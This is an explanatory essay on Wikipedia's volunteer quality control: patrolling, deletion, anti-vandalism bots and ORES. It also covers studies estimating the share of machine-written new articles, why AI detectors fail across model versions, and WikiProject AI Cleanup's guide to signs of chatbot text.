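# How Wikipedia's volunteers check machine-written text, and what this shows about the limits of human review

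## How Wikipedia checked contributions before chatbots

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and check. It has more than 300 language editions, each with its own contributors and rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit organisation, owns and runs the servers, but its staff leave editorial decisions to the volunteers except in rare cases, such as when content breaks US law. Anyone may edit almost any page without giving a name, and most changes appear to readers as soon as the editor saves them.

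In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on a great deal of text and writes fluent prose on request. Since then anyone has been able to produce an encyclopedia-style page within seconds, but checking such a page against its sources still takes a person minutes or hours. Nearly every edit, argument and deletion on Wikipedia leaves a record, so its volunteers' efforts to review machine-written text (text whose wording comes mainly from an LLM) are unusually well documented. The volunteers responded with rules and tools they had built over the previous twenty years for other problems.

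### Publishing first, checking afterwards

Wikipedia mostly publishes contributions before anyone checks them, whereas a conventional encyclopedia has an editor read each entry first. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) reports that the English edition receives about 142,000 edits a day, all of which go live without review. Volunteers known as patrollers watch a public feed of recent changes and undo, or "revert", the bad ones. Every page keeps its full history, so a revert takes a click or two and restores the earlier text exactly.

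Three core rules determine what content may stay in an article. Verifiability requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source, and an editor who adds a disputed claim must supply one. Neutrality requires an article to present the significant views in such sources fairly and roughly in proportion to their prominence there. The rule against original research excludes claims that no reliable source has published, including any conclusion that an editor reaches by combining sources but that appears in none of them.

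All three rules concern the relation between a sentence and its source, so a reviewer (any volunteer who checks other people's edits, drafts or new pages) can apply them without the expertise to judge whether the sentence is true. But the reviewer does have to read the source. Wikipedians use the term "failed verification" when a cited source is real but does not support the claim, and nobody can tell that from the article alone. None of the three rules concerns how a sentence was produced, and English Wikipedia did not ban LLM-written article text until March 2026.

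Editors settle disputes by consensus. They argue about wording and sources on each article's talk page, where arguments based on Wikipedia's rules are supposed to count for more than the number of people on each side. Volunteers also write and amend the rules by consensus, and each language edition has its own. There is no chief editor who can ban a certain kind of text, so someone has to propose the ban and persuade the editors who join the discussion.

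### The path of a new article

Several years before ChatGPT, English Wikipedia began requiring accounts to be at least four days old and have made ten edits before they could create articles directly. Halfaker and Geiger cite this restriction as a case of Wikipedians blocking a type of contribution because they lacked the labour to check it.

The newcomer instead submits a draft to Articles for Creation, a queue in which volunteers review drafts before publication. A reviewer checks whether the engineer is notable, which on Wikipedia means that independent, reliable sources have covered him in some depth. The reviewer also looks for copied text, advertising and missing references, then either moves the draft into the encyclopedia or declines it with a reason. The author can revise and resubmit a declined draft.

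An author with an older account can skip the queue and publish an article immediately. The article then joins the list for new page patrol, in which volunteers check pages that are already public. A patroller asks much the same questions as a draft reviewer, but readers may already be using the page. The patroller can mark the page as reviewed, move it back to draft, nominate it for deletion, or leave it up with cleanup tags.

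A cleanup tag is a visible notice that something needs repair. Some tags sit at the top of a page and warn, for example, that it has too few sources. Others, such as "citation needed" and "failed verification", follow a single sentence. Adding a tag takes seconds, but volunteers make the repair when they feel like it, with no deadline. Mathiassen and Jabr (2025), in *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems*, studied how bots, appeals to policy and the number of contributors affect the cleanup time of 4,473 such problems on Wikipedia. They measure cleanup time from when someone detects a problem, which is sensible for studying repair but leaves out errors that nobody notices.

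A patroller who thinks an article should not exist has three options. The fastest is speedy deletion. Any editor can tag a page for it, and an administrator, a volunteer to whom the community has given extra powers, can then delete the page immediately. Administrators may do this only on listed grounds, which include vandalism, advertising, copyright violation and test pages. Since August 2025 the list has also included G15, which covers LLM-generated pages that show no sign of human review. Most deletions are speedy deletions. If a page fits none of the grounds but the case seems uncontroversial, an editor can use proposed deletion, which removes the page after seven days if nobody objects. Anyone can object by removing the tag.

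Otherwise the engineer's article goes to Articles for deletion, a public discussion that normally lasts a week. Editors look for sources, cite policies and recommend keeping the page, deleting it, or merging it into another. An experienced editor, usually an administrator, then judges what the consensus is. An author who disagrees can appeal to a separate board, Deletion review. In 2021 editors nominated about 20,000 articles. Roughly 60% of nominations end with the article deleted, and roughly a quarter end with it kept.

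This last procedure is careful, but it takes a lot of editors' scarce attention. Between 2005 and 2018, about 161,000 editors took part in deletion discussions, but 1,218 of them, less than one per cent, made half of the recommendations. The page generally stays up during the week of discussion, with a notice at the top.

### Bots, ClueBot NG and ORES

Patrollers could not keep up with the volume of edits by reading alone. Halfaker and Geiger put that volume at about 290,000 edits a day across all language editions. At ten edits a minute, which they call an aggressive pace fit only for spotting blatant trouble, reading them all would take 483 hours of labour a day, or about 240 people working two hours each without duplicating each other's work. A reasonably good vandalism-detection model can narrow the edits that people need to review to 10% of the total and still catch nearly all of the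 most blatant vandalism, which cuts the work to 48 hours a day, or 24 people.

Wikipedia has allowed bots, programs that edit on their own, since 2002. Volunteers on the relevant language edition must approve each bot before it runs, and a human operator must supervise it. One of the earliest, rambot, turned US census data into short articles about towns. ClueBot, from 2007, used simple rules of thumb to recognise likely vandalism. Its successor, ClueBot NG, started in 2010 and uses a neural network trained on past examples. It scores new edits and reverts those above a threshold without a person checking them first.

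Two measures describe how well such a program works. Both also apply to AI detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether an LLM wrote a text. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a program wrongly flags. For an AI detector, this is the share of human-written texts that it marks as machine-written. The detection rate, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of targeted items that a program flags. For an AI detector, this is the share of machine-written texts that it flags.

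A stricter threshold makes ClueBot NG revert fewer good edits but also catch less vandalism. According to the bot's own Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, a threshold that holds the false positive rate to 0.1% catches about 40% of all vandalism, while an older setting allowed 0.25% and caught about 55%. Out of every 100,000 good edits, the stricter setting risks about 100 wrongful reverts and the older one about 250, before further filters that lower both numbers. The percentages come from a random sample of edits, each reviewed by at least two people. At the stricter setting, the bot lets more than half of vandalism through by design, because it acts alone and so has to be nearly always right. People deal with the vandalism it misses.

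The Wikimedia Foundation launched ORES in late 2015 as a service for those people and the makers of their tools. Given an edit, ORES returned a probability that it was damaging, typically within about a second. A bot, a patrolling tool or a person then decided what to do, including whether to revert the edit. By the time of Halfaker and Geiger's paper, ORES offered 110 classifiers covering 44 languages. Some estimated whether an editor had acted in good faith, which patrollers had asked for because they wanted to respond differently to clumsy newcomers and vandals. Others graded the quality of whole articles.

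A person still had to check the edits flagged by the English "damaging" model, because most of them were harmless. In the paper's test set of 19,445 edits, 743 were damaging, and the model flagged 412 of those (55%). It also flagged 713 of the 18,702 harmless edits. That is a false positive rate of just under 4%, but harmless edits were so much more common that they made up most of the flags. With the threshold set to catch three quarters of the damage, the false positive rate rose to 8.7%, and fewer than one flagged edit in four was damaging. This still helped patrollers, because it removed almost 90% of the reading, but a bot that reverted every flagged edit would mostly have undone harmless ones.

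Patrollers worked through the flagged edits with volunteer-written programs such as Huggle. R. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes described Huggle in a 2010 study of how Wikipedians banned one vandal. Lyudmila Vaseva's *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"* quotes the study at length. Huggle queued incoming edits with the most suspicious first. An edit ranked higher if it removed a lot of text, or if its author was unregistered or had been warned before. The patroller could revert an edit and warn its author with one click, and after four warnings an administrator would usually block the account for a time. Geiger and Ribes observed that Huggle let volunteers patrol with "little to no knowledge of the content of the article at hand".

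In their article on Wikipedia's rise and decline, Halfaker and colleagues name the algorithmic tools for rejecting contributions as one of the key causes of falling newcomer retention. *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) reports from their data that the proportion of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006, but more of them were having their work reverted in their first session. Reviewers start out as newcomers, so a filter that saves reviewers work now can leave Wikipedia with fewer of them later. Any tool that wrongly flags beginners' writing as a chatbot's carries the same risk.

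### The outages of 2011

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a stretch. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these outages as natural experiments that could show how much the volunteers depended on the bot. The rest of the quality control system (other bots, people using tools like Huggle, and people working by hand) carried on as before, so comparing periods with and without the bot gives an estimate of what it contributed. They measured time to revert, the interval between an edit and the later edit that undoes it. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) calls this a longstanding metric in research on the site.

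When ClueBot NG was offline, the overall time to revert almost doubled. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during an outage was reverted at first, but other bots and volunteers got to those edits later. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that the rest of the system took over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

The result is partly reassuring, because Wikipedia kept working and volunteers eventually removed the damage. But readers saw bad text for longer, and the people who removed it had less time for anything else. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public interest, stresses this lost time in its account of the study, noting that Wikipedians would rather spend it writing articles. The outages were also short, and volunteers who can cover for a missing bot for two weeks may not be able to do so for two years. The measure counts only edits that somebody eventually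 undid, so it works well for vandalism that any volunteer can recognise but poorly for errors that look correct.

### Why plausible text costs more to check

Crude vandalism was easy for this system to handle because the evidence is in the edit itself. A patroller who sees that someone has replaced a page with an obscenity doesn't need to consult a source or know the subject, and can repair the page in less time than the vandal took to spoil it. Corrections were fast even before ClueBot NG. In a small survey of 100 articles in The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, 25 had been vandalised at some point. Someone had corrected the latest instance in 23 of those, and the median correction took four minutes.

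The classifiers also relied on surface features of the text. Halfaker and Geiger describe how the vandalism model for Italian Wikipedia counted "ha" as a sign of vandalism, because vandals in many languages type English laughter. In Italian, "ha" is a form of the verb "to have", so the model kept flagging people who had only corrected a verb, until Italian volunteers sorted its mistakes by type and the engineers took the word off the list. Laughter, slang and missing paragraphs are useful signals as long as vandals write badly or don't care how they write.

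A fluent paragraph with footnotes offers none of these signals. Suppose the article on the bridge engineer reads well and cites twenty sources. For each citation, a reviewer has to find out whether the source exists, get hold of it (it may be a book, paywalled, or in another language), find the passage, and compare it with the sentence it is supposed to support. If the first footnote is correct, the second may still be wrong. The anti-vandalism bots cannot check the content behind a link that someone has inserted, as reframe[Tech] points out, so a person must look. If each citation takes five minutes, which is optimistic for anything not freely available online, the article takes an hour and forty minutes. Halfaker and Geiger's patroller, at ten edits a minute, would have reviewed a thousand edits in that time.

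Bad material in a new article is also harder to remove than an obscenity added to an existing one, because editors have no earlier good version to restore. If the article mixes sound claims with unsupported ones, someone must either go through it sentence by sentence or persuade other editors in a deletion discussion that it is not worth saving.

Measurements of speed loosely fit this picture. Halfaker and Geiger write that most damaging edits disappear within seconds. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) looked at article edits that newcomers made within 14-day windows and counted all reverts, including those of well-meant mistakes. When another editor reverted the edit, the median delay was 105 minutes, excluding reverts made after more than 48 hours. The two figures cover different edits, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much longer subtle problems take to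 catch. Some hoaxes, which are fabricated articles or claims, stayed on Wikipedia for years.

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to help people reliably judge AI output when there is too much of it, or it is too difficult, to check unaided. Huggle, ClueBot NG and ORES were an early and fairly successful way to handle the volume, for a kind of bad text that people could judge at a glance.

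When people could not judge a text at a glance, the effort of writing it still protected Wikipedia, though unintentionally. A hoaxer or a publicist needed hours to write a convincing article with twenty footnotes, about as long as a reviewer needed to check it, so few people bothered.

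## Measuring how much new Wikipedia text is machine-written

LLMs removed this protection. The extra work this makes for reviewers depends on how many people use LLMs to write articles, and nobody can count them directly. Contributors often don't say they used an LLM, and a page's history records who saved the text but not how they wrote it.

Researchers take a sample of new pages, run an AI detector on them and count how many it flags. Detectors wrongly flag some human-written pages and miss some machine-written ones, so the count needs a correction. The right correction depends on which LLMs people are using, and that keeps changing.

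### New pages in August 2024

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, sampled articles from Wikipedia's public lists of new pages. After dropping pages under 100 words, they had 2,909 English, 3,907 German, 3,138 French and 3,003 Italian articles created in August 2024. For comparison, they used between 2,306 and 4,399 articles per language from before March 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, and assumed that people had written them.

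They ran two detectors. GPTZero is a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. It estimates the probability that a text is entirely machine-written, entirely human-written or a mixture, and the team used the first of these numbers. Binoculars is open source, and it relies on the way LLMs produce text, which is by predicting the next word again and again. The perplexity of a text is high when its words are ones that an LLM would rarely have predicted. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does any text on a very familiar subject. Binoculars therefore uses two LLMs and divides:

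score = log(perplexity under model 1) / log(cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2)

Cross-perplexity measures how badly the two models' predictions match each other on the same text. Both quantities tend to rise when the subject is unusual, so the division partly cancels that effect. Text is flagged if its score falls below a chosen threshold.

Brooks and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the older articles. At that setting, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new English articles, or 5.36%, and Binoculars flagged 96, or 3.3%. Subtracting the 1% that GPTZero would probably have flagged even if none were machine-written leaves 4.36%, which they present as a lower bound on the share of new articles with significant machine-written content.

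The overlap between the two tools is good evidence that most of this rise was real. They agreed on 45 of the new English articles, whereas unrelated flags would have coincided on about five. Among the older English articles GPTZero and Binoculars flagged 39 and 31, and not one article appeared on both lists, so the false flags seem to come from quirks of each tool. (Since 39 of 2,965 is 1.3%, the 4.36% may be a few tenths of a point too high.)

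The comparison also assumes that old and new articles differ mainly in how people wrote them. But old articles have had years of editing, which could affect their scores. The team found that heavily edited old articles scored slightly more like machine text, so this effect would, if anything, make the estimate too low.

The detectors flagged lower percentages in the other three languages, but both were made mainly for English and probably miss more machine-written text elsewhere. One person can also substantially affect these percentages. In the Italian sample, one prolific contributor had translated 57 articles, almost 2% of the total, from French Wikipedia. Binoculars flagged all of them, while GPTZero flagged none.

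The flagged English articles had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for new articles in general, and about a fifth as many links for their length. The team then read the edit histories of the 45 articles that both tools had flagged. Eight promoted a business, a website or something similar. One described a British country estate with supposedly notable former residents. The house was up for sale, and the article's references were all dead links except for a town council page that did not mention the estate.

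Another eight flagged articles pushed one side of a political subject. A user who wrote five of the flagged articles, all on Albanian history, changed the outcome of a conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" in an existing article, and within the hour created a new article about that conflict. Administrators later banned the user for running multiple accounts.

Other flagged pages were decent. Some came from people who knew a narrow subject, such as fungi or snake breeds, and seemed to use an LLM as a writing aid. Their citations were often good. Three pages were declared translations. Most of the 45 already carried a warning from a volunteer or a bot. This is encouraging, but articles that two detectors both flag are probably also the easiest for people to spot.

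### From flags to a true share

The share of pages a detector flags depends on the true share of machine-written pages *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*.

flagged share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of new pages, has a false positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of machine-written pages. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 4.5%. Out of 1,000 pages, about 45 are machine-written. The detector flags about 40 of those and about 10 of the other 955, so about one flag in five is wrong.

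The 5% of pages flagged is close to the 4.5% that were machine-written, because the false flags and the misses partly cancel out. They don't cancel out for an administrator judging a single page, and a fifth of the flagged authors wrote their own text. The proportion of wrong flags also rises as machine-written pages get rarer. If only 1% of pages were machine-written, the same detector would flag about 9 machine-written pages and about 10 human-written ones in every 1,000. ORES had the same problem with vandalism.

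The formula also shows why 4.36% is a lower bound. Subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share leaves *p* × (*d* − *f*), which is always smaller than *p*. To estimate *p* itself, Brooks and colleagues would have needed the detection rate, which they chose not to guess. Measuring it would have meant creating artificial examples of all the ways Wikipedians might use an LLM. The 5.36% that GPTZero flagged would imply a true share of 4.9% if it caught 90% of the machine-written articles, and 8.9% if it caught only half.

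### Counting words instead of pages

Another method looks for words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally", instead of using a detector. A large body of text should contain more of these words as LLMs contribute more of it. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this increase in English Wikipedia by comparing articles in eight broad categories, including art, biology, mathematics and sports, as they stood on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025.

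To learn which words an LLM favours, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini revise passages from Featured Articles, which volunteers have judged to be Wikipedia's best, and measured how much the frequency of each word changed. They then estimated what fraction of LLM-revised text would best explain the changes in real articles. For example, if revision doubles the frequency of a word, and the word has become 1% more common on Wikipedia, then about 1% of the text appears to have gone through an LLM. The actual estimate combines many words and subtracts the slow drift in vocabulary that began before ChatGPT.

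The result was an LLM influence of about 1% in some categories by the start of 2025. This is consistent with the 5% of new articles that were flagged. The categories consist mostly of text that people wrote before 2022, so the share influenced by LLMs can be much larger in new text than in the total.

However, the figure is rough. Huang and colleagues report that it changes depending on which words and articles are chosen. Most of their other measures of style moved in the direction that LLM revision would push them, but Wikipedia's articles have come to use the passive voice more, while LLMs use it less. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also pick up its vocabulary, and counting words does not distinguish their writing from pasted chatbot text. The method also cannot identify individual machine-written pages, so it is useful for checking the detectors but not for reviewing pages.

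### The later estimate and its fall

Ellia Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove machine-written text that breaks Wikipedia's rules. In an October 2026 interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Lebleu gave newer figures, worked out with the detector company Pangram. About 20% of new articles and drafts were machine-written at the end of 2025, compared with 15 to 16% in early 2026.

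These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from August 2024, because Lebleu's figures include drafts, many of them by newcomers, and Pangram is a different detector with different errors. Machine-written text very probably became more common between the two dates, but the size of the increase can't be worked out from these figures.

The fall in early 2026 is harder to interpret. Some people may have stopped submitting unreviewed LLM pages because administrators had been deleting them under G15 for several months. Alternatively, Pangram may have been detecting a smaller share of machine-written text.

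Missed machine-written text is a bigger worry here than false positives. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that when the non-profit ran Pangram on years of old student work, Pangram flagged nothing from before late 2022. If the false positive rate is zero, the flagged share is the true share multiplied by the detection rate. If the true share stays at 20%, the detector flags 20% of pages at a detection rate of 100%, but only 15.5% at a detection rate of 77.5%. The whole fall in the flagged share could therefore have happened with no drop in the share of machine-written pages.

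### How a trained detector works and why it ages

Binoculars needs only a threshold, not examples of machine-written text, but most commercial detectors, including Pangram, are trained on such examples. The developer collects many texts written by people and many written by LLMs, and chooses a small language model that needs little computing power to run. Training adjusts this model, example by example, until it gives the machine-written texts higher scores. The developer then tests it on human-written texts it has not seen and sets the threshold so that the detector flags very few of them.

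A detector learns for itself whatever separates the human-written examples in its training data from the machine-written ones, including accidental differences in how someone assembled them. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation that has used Pangram to study web pages, points out that people use em dashes and Oxford commas too, and that trained detectors also learn subtler statistical patterns. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on whole articles written by an LLM and found that it relied heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#", which LLMs put around section headings. A contributor can delete those marks in seconds, and the next LLM may not produce them.

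Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how much a new LLM can worsen a detector's performance. They used scientific abstracts, not Wikipedia articles. They took 4,000 abstracts from 2009 to 2018 from the journal PNAS and had 23 LLM versions rewrite each one. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released these versions between June 2023 and August 2026. Each LLM first reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then expanded the list into a new abstract. This produced almost 92,000 usable rewrites.

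The researchers trained detectors on the pairs of originals and rewrites, and set each threshold to flag 1% of other human-written abstracts. A detector trained on the same LLM version it was judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. But a new LLM reaches the public before anyone has trained a detector on it. To imitate this, the researchers trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way, detection still exceeded 85%, with a median of 95.4%.

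The other two results were very different. Detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites. Detectors trained on Meta's Llama models had caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites before being trained on any of them, but they caught only 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, its successor in the study.

So a detector fails suddenly rather than gradually, and it may work well on several new releases in a row before it does. A detector trained once on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, while one trained once on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onwards.

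Differences in vocabulary may explain much of this. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of LLM versions used each word, on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. The further apart two versions were, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A developer could therefore compare word frequencies when a new LLM comes out to get an early warning that a detector may do badly on it, although the correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures.

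Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A Wikipedia article generated in 2023 may still be online, and a detector updated only for current LLMs could classify it as human-written.

### Combining detectors

One remedy is to cover every LLM version at once, which Nakajima and Mizuno tried in two ways. They ran all 23 specialised detectors on each abstract and flagged it if any detector did. This caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, compared with about 1% for each detector alone. (If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%.) They also trained a single detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions. It made few false flags and caught most versions well, but it missed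 a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included rewrites from that version.

They also tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts and 400 rewrites by each LLM version. It wrongly flagged one of the human-written abstracts. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

| Method | Human-written abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
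|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, any one of which can flag | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23, with a stricter joint threshold | about 1% | about 1 in 6 |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

The second row looks like the best compromise, but it requires someone to train another detector for every release. Pangram's setting makes sense if the worst outcome is a false accusation. Its drawback for measuring how much text is machine-written is that the count can depend more on which LLM is popular than on how many people use one.

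These results don't settle why Lebleu's figures fell. Muse-Glimmer cannot be the cause, because Meta released it months later, and Pangram did well on GPT-5, which was already available. The study does show that a drop in the detection rate from 100% to 77.5% would not be unusual, but the exact percentages may not carry over to Wikipedia. The study used short abstracts that LLMs had rewritten, closely following the content of a human original, whereas an LLM that writes a whole article from a one-line request probably leaves more traces. The study also left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. To find out what happened in early 2026, someone would have to test the version of Pangram behind the estimate on articles from the LLMs people were using then.

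The study also casts some doubt on the 2024 count. Binoculars was among four free detectors that missed more than two thirds of each LLM version's rewrites. If it did as badly on new Wikipedia articles, its 3.3% figure would imply a true share of at least 7%.

Better estimates account for both false flags and missed machine-written text, and for how the rates of these errors vary. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, did this for 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often their detectors raised false flags, separately by language, text length and kind of site. They used texts of known origin to measure how much the detectors missed. Their statistical model then included the uncertainty about both error rates in the final result.

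They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that an LLM had written or edited. The share was 11.6% among the few hundred most linked-to sites, which include Wikimedia's. Both figures cover old and new pages online, so they are not comparable with Lebleu's, and the second is weak evidence about Wikipedia in particular. The method would suit Wikipedia well, because Wikipedia has millions of dated pages from before ChatGPT. The correction for LLM text that the method misses is the weaker half, because it depends on examples from known LLMs. One unfamiliar model with a new vocabulary could still make the estimate too low.

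### Single edits

All the page counts cover new articles or drafts, but most work on Wikipedia is on existing articles, where someone might ask an LLM to write one paragraph or tidy a sentence. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around such tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Four LLMs wrote the opening paragraph of a new section, summarised an article for its introduction, or reworded a biased passage to make it neutral. For the paragraphs, the LLMs could use material from a web search. The human-written texts all dated from before ChatGPT.

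Half of the test texts were human-written, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Detectors trained for the task averaged 78%, and those that work without training, such as Binoculars, averaged 58%. Summaries were easiest, at about 89% for the trained detectors, perhaps because Wikipedia introductions have a distinctive style. Reworded single sentences were hardest, with the trained detectors scoring 61 to 65% and the others close to 50%. In the human-made English corrections that the LLMs were given as examples, editors deleted only 14% of the words on average and added 7%, so a similar edit by an LLM gives a detector very little evidence.

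Detectors had scored much higher in earlier tests because those tests used whole articles. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba and colleagues ran four ready-made detectors on articles that GPT-4o had written from a simple prompt asking for a Wikipedia article on a given subject. All four scored above 93%, but they scored only 47 to 73% on realistic editing tasks. Detectors trained on these tasks did better on them and also did well on whole articles, but training on whole articles did not help detectors recognise edits. Neither benchmark measures how often Wikipedians use LLMs for these tasks, which the researchers chose from surveys and interviews about what editors find useful.

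Even a detector that is 78% accurate would be of little use to patrollers. If it caught 78% of machine-written edits and wrongly flagged 22% of the others, and 5% of edits were machine-written, it would flag 39 edits correctly and 209 wrongly out of every 1,000. At those rates, English Wikipedia's 142,000 daily edits would produce about 35,000 flags a day, and nearly 30,000 of them would be wrong.

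## The volunteers' guide to signs of AI writing

With error rates like these, a detector can flag edits for a closer look, but a person has to judge whether AI wrote them. Wikipedia's volunteers have been working out how to do that since 2023, when a few of them founded WikiProject AI Cleanup.

In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, Lebleu describes how the project began. Some editors kept finding unnatural prose that looked like a chatbot's, and they were able to produce a similar style with ChatGPT. In doing so they learned some catchphrases that helped them find the most egregious articles quickly, and they set up the project to collect such findings. Reproducing the style was a sensible test, but it showed only that a chatbot could have written the suspect text. How much a catchphrase proves also depends on how often people use it.

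By 2025 WikiProject AI Cleanup had published a guide, *Signs of AI writing*, which The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* called the project's most thorough resource so far. The late October 2026 version contains dated examples from real articles, drafts and comments. Volunteers have added separate pages on markup and talk-page comments, and a quiz for editors to test themselves. The guide is advisory and is not Wikipedia policy.

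Most of the signs do little harm in themselves. An editor can remove excessive bold type in a minute. But the volunteers ask people not to stop there, because the same page may also contain unsupported claims, and removing the bold type removes the clue that someone should check for them.

### Leftover chatbot text and markup

Some contributors paste in a chatbot's entire reply, including the part addressed to them. A user page from May 2025 contained the sentence "Here's a template for your wiki user page." A draft about the company CureMD, from August 2025, ended with an offer to help submit it to Wikipedia. In February 2026 someone added a reference to the article on Nelly Joy with "PASTE_SPOTIFY_TRACK_URL_HERE" in place of a link. All of these are hard to explain innocently, and the speedy deletion ground G15 relies on the most objective signs of this sort.

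Markup can be nearly as conclusive. Wikipedia has its own formatting code, in which equals signs mark a heading and apostrophes mark bold type. Chatbots often use Markdown instead, which uses number signs and asterisks. Some people write Markdown by habit, so a stray asterisk is weak evidence. But ChatGPT sometimes leaves its internal citation codes in the text, and WikiProject AI Cleanup treats those as unambiguous. Another sign is a new draft that already carries a notice that a reviewer declined it, with no reason given. This happens when a chatbot offers to add the code for submitting a draft but supplies the code for a declined one. The author then typically asks the help desk why the reviewer left no feedback.

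Even strong evidence that an editor used a chatbot may show little about who wrote the text. ChatGPT often adds a tag with its own name to the web addresses it cites. The tag almost certainly means that ChatGPT supplied the link, but some editors write their own text and use a chatbot only to look for sources. The page history usually shows whether the text or the link was added first.

### Invented and irrelevant citations

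A chatbot can cite an article that does not exist, with a plausible author, journal and page number. In one of the guide's examples, ChatGPT cited a 1967 paper on Ohm's law by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than 30 years earlier. The citation's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, belonged to something else. In December 2023 someone added text on computers in brain-injury rehabilitation to the article on cognitive orthotics and cited a paper about metals in an enzyme. The chatbot had apparently numbered its sources and turned "source 3" into a link to record number 3 in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

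Software can easily catch some made-up references. The last digit of a book's ISBN is calculated from the others, so a made-up 13-digit number has about a one in ten chance of being valid. A dead link is weaker evidence, since pages often disappear, but several dead links in a new article, none of them in the Internet Archive, suggest that the pages never existed.

People also make odd citation errors. Between 2018 and 2023, a quirk of Wikipedia's visual editor led many editors to cite irrelevant PubMed papers by accident, and a list of Disney television films cited a paper on rat livers. WikiProject AI Cleanup therefore advises asking the editor what happened before assuming that a chatbot invented the source.

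Unlike the other signs, bad citations break the verifiability rule no matter who wrote the text, so a reviewer can remove the claim without settling whether a chatbot was involved. But the quick checks only establish whether a source exists. Another example in the guide cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative* for a claim about Edmund Burke. The book is real, but a search of its full text finds no mention of Burke. Chatbots that can search the web now cite real pages more often, so reviewers more often have to check a source's contents, which takes longer.

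### Wording and structure

LLMs tend to write statements that would fit many subjects. In WikiProject AI Cleanup's illustration, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander and less informative. The same tendency produces comments on significance at the ends of sentences. A 2024 edit described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". LLMs also tend to replace plain verbs with more elaborate ones. A 2023 revision of the article on the Los Angeles Art Association replaced the statement that a gallery "is" its exhibition arm with one that it "serves as" its exhibition space.

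People also write like this, and LLMs learned it from them. So the volunteers think one or two such words may be a coincidence, but they consider many of them in an edit made after 2022 to be one of the strongest signs of AI writing.

Some invented numbers show why combinations matter. Suppose 5% of new articles are machine-written, and a certain phrase is five times as common in those as in the others. The odds that an article containing *n* such phrases is machine-written are then:

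odds = (5 / 95) × 5ⁿ

With one phrase, the probability that the text is machine-written is about 21%, so an accusation would usually be wrong. With two phrases it is 57%, and with three it is 87%. These figures assume that the phrases occur independently, but a publicist who writes "vibrant" is more likely than other people to write "renowned", so the real probabilities rise more slowly.

### Behaviour

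A contributor's other edits can also be evidence. If someone's talk-page comments are full of mistakes and their articles have none, a chatbot may have written the articles. WikiProject AI Cleanup also notes that the style of people who have used chatbots for years changes with the models, so their 2023 edits resemble the output of 2023 LLMs and their 2025 edits resemble that of 2025 LLMs. A style that has stayed the same since before ChatGPT suggests that the contributor isn't using a chatbot.

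Fast editing can also be a sign of AI writing. Nobody can type several long articles within a few minutes, although a person may have prepared them offline and posted them together. Some accounts make dozens of quick, harmless-looking changes to unrelated articles to reach the edit count that unlocks more editing rights, and chatbots make this easy. But the volunteers warn that someone who adds a lot of machine-written text quickly may not be trying to gain those rights.

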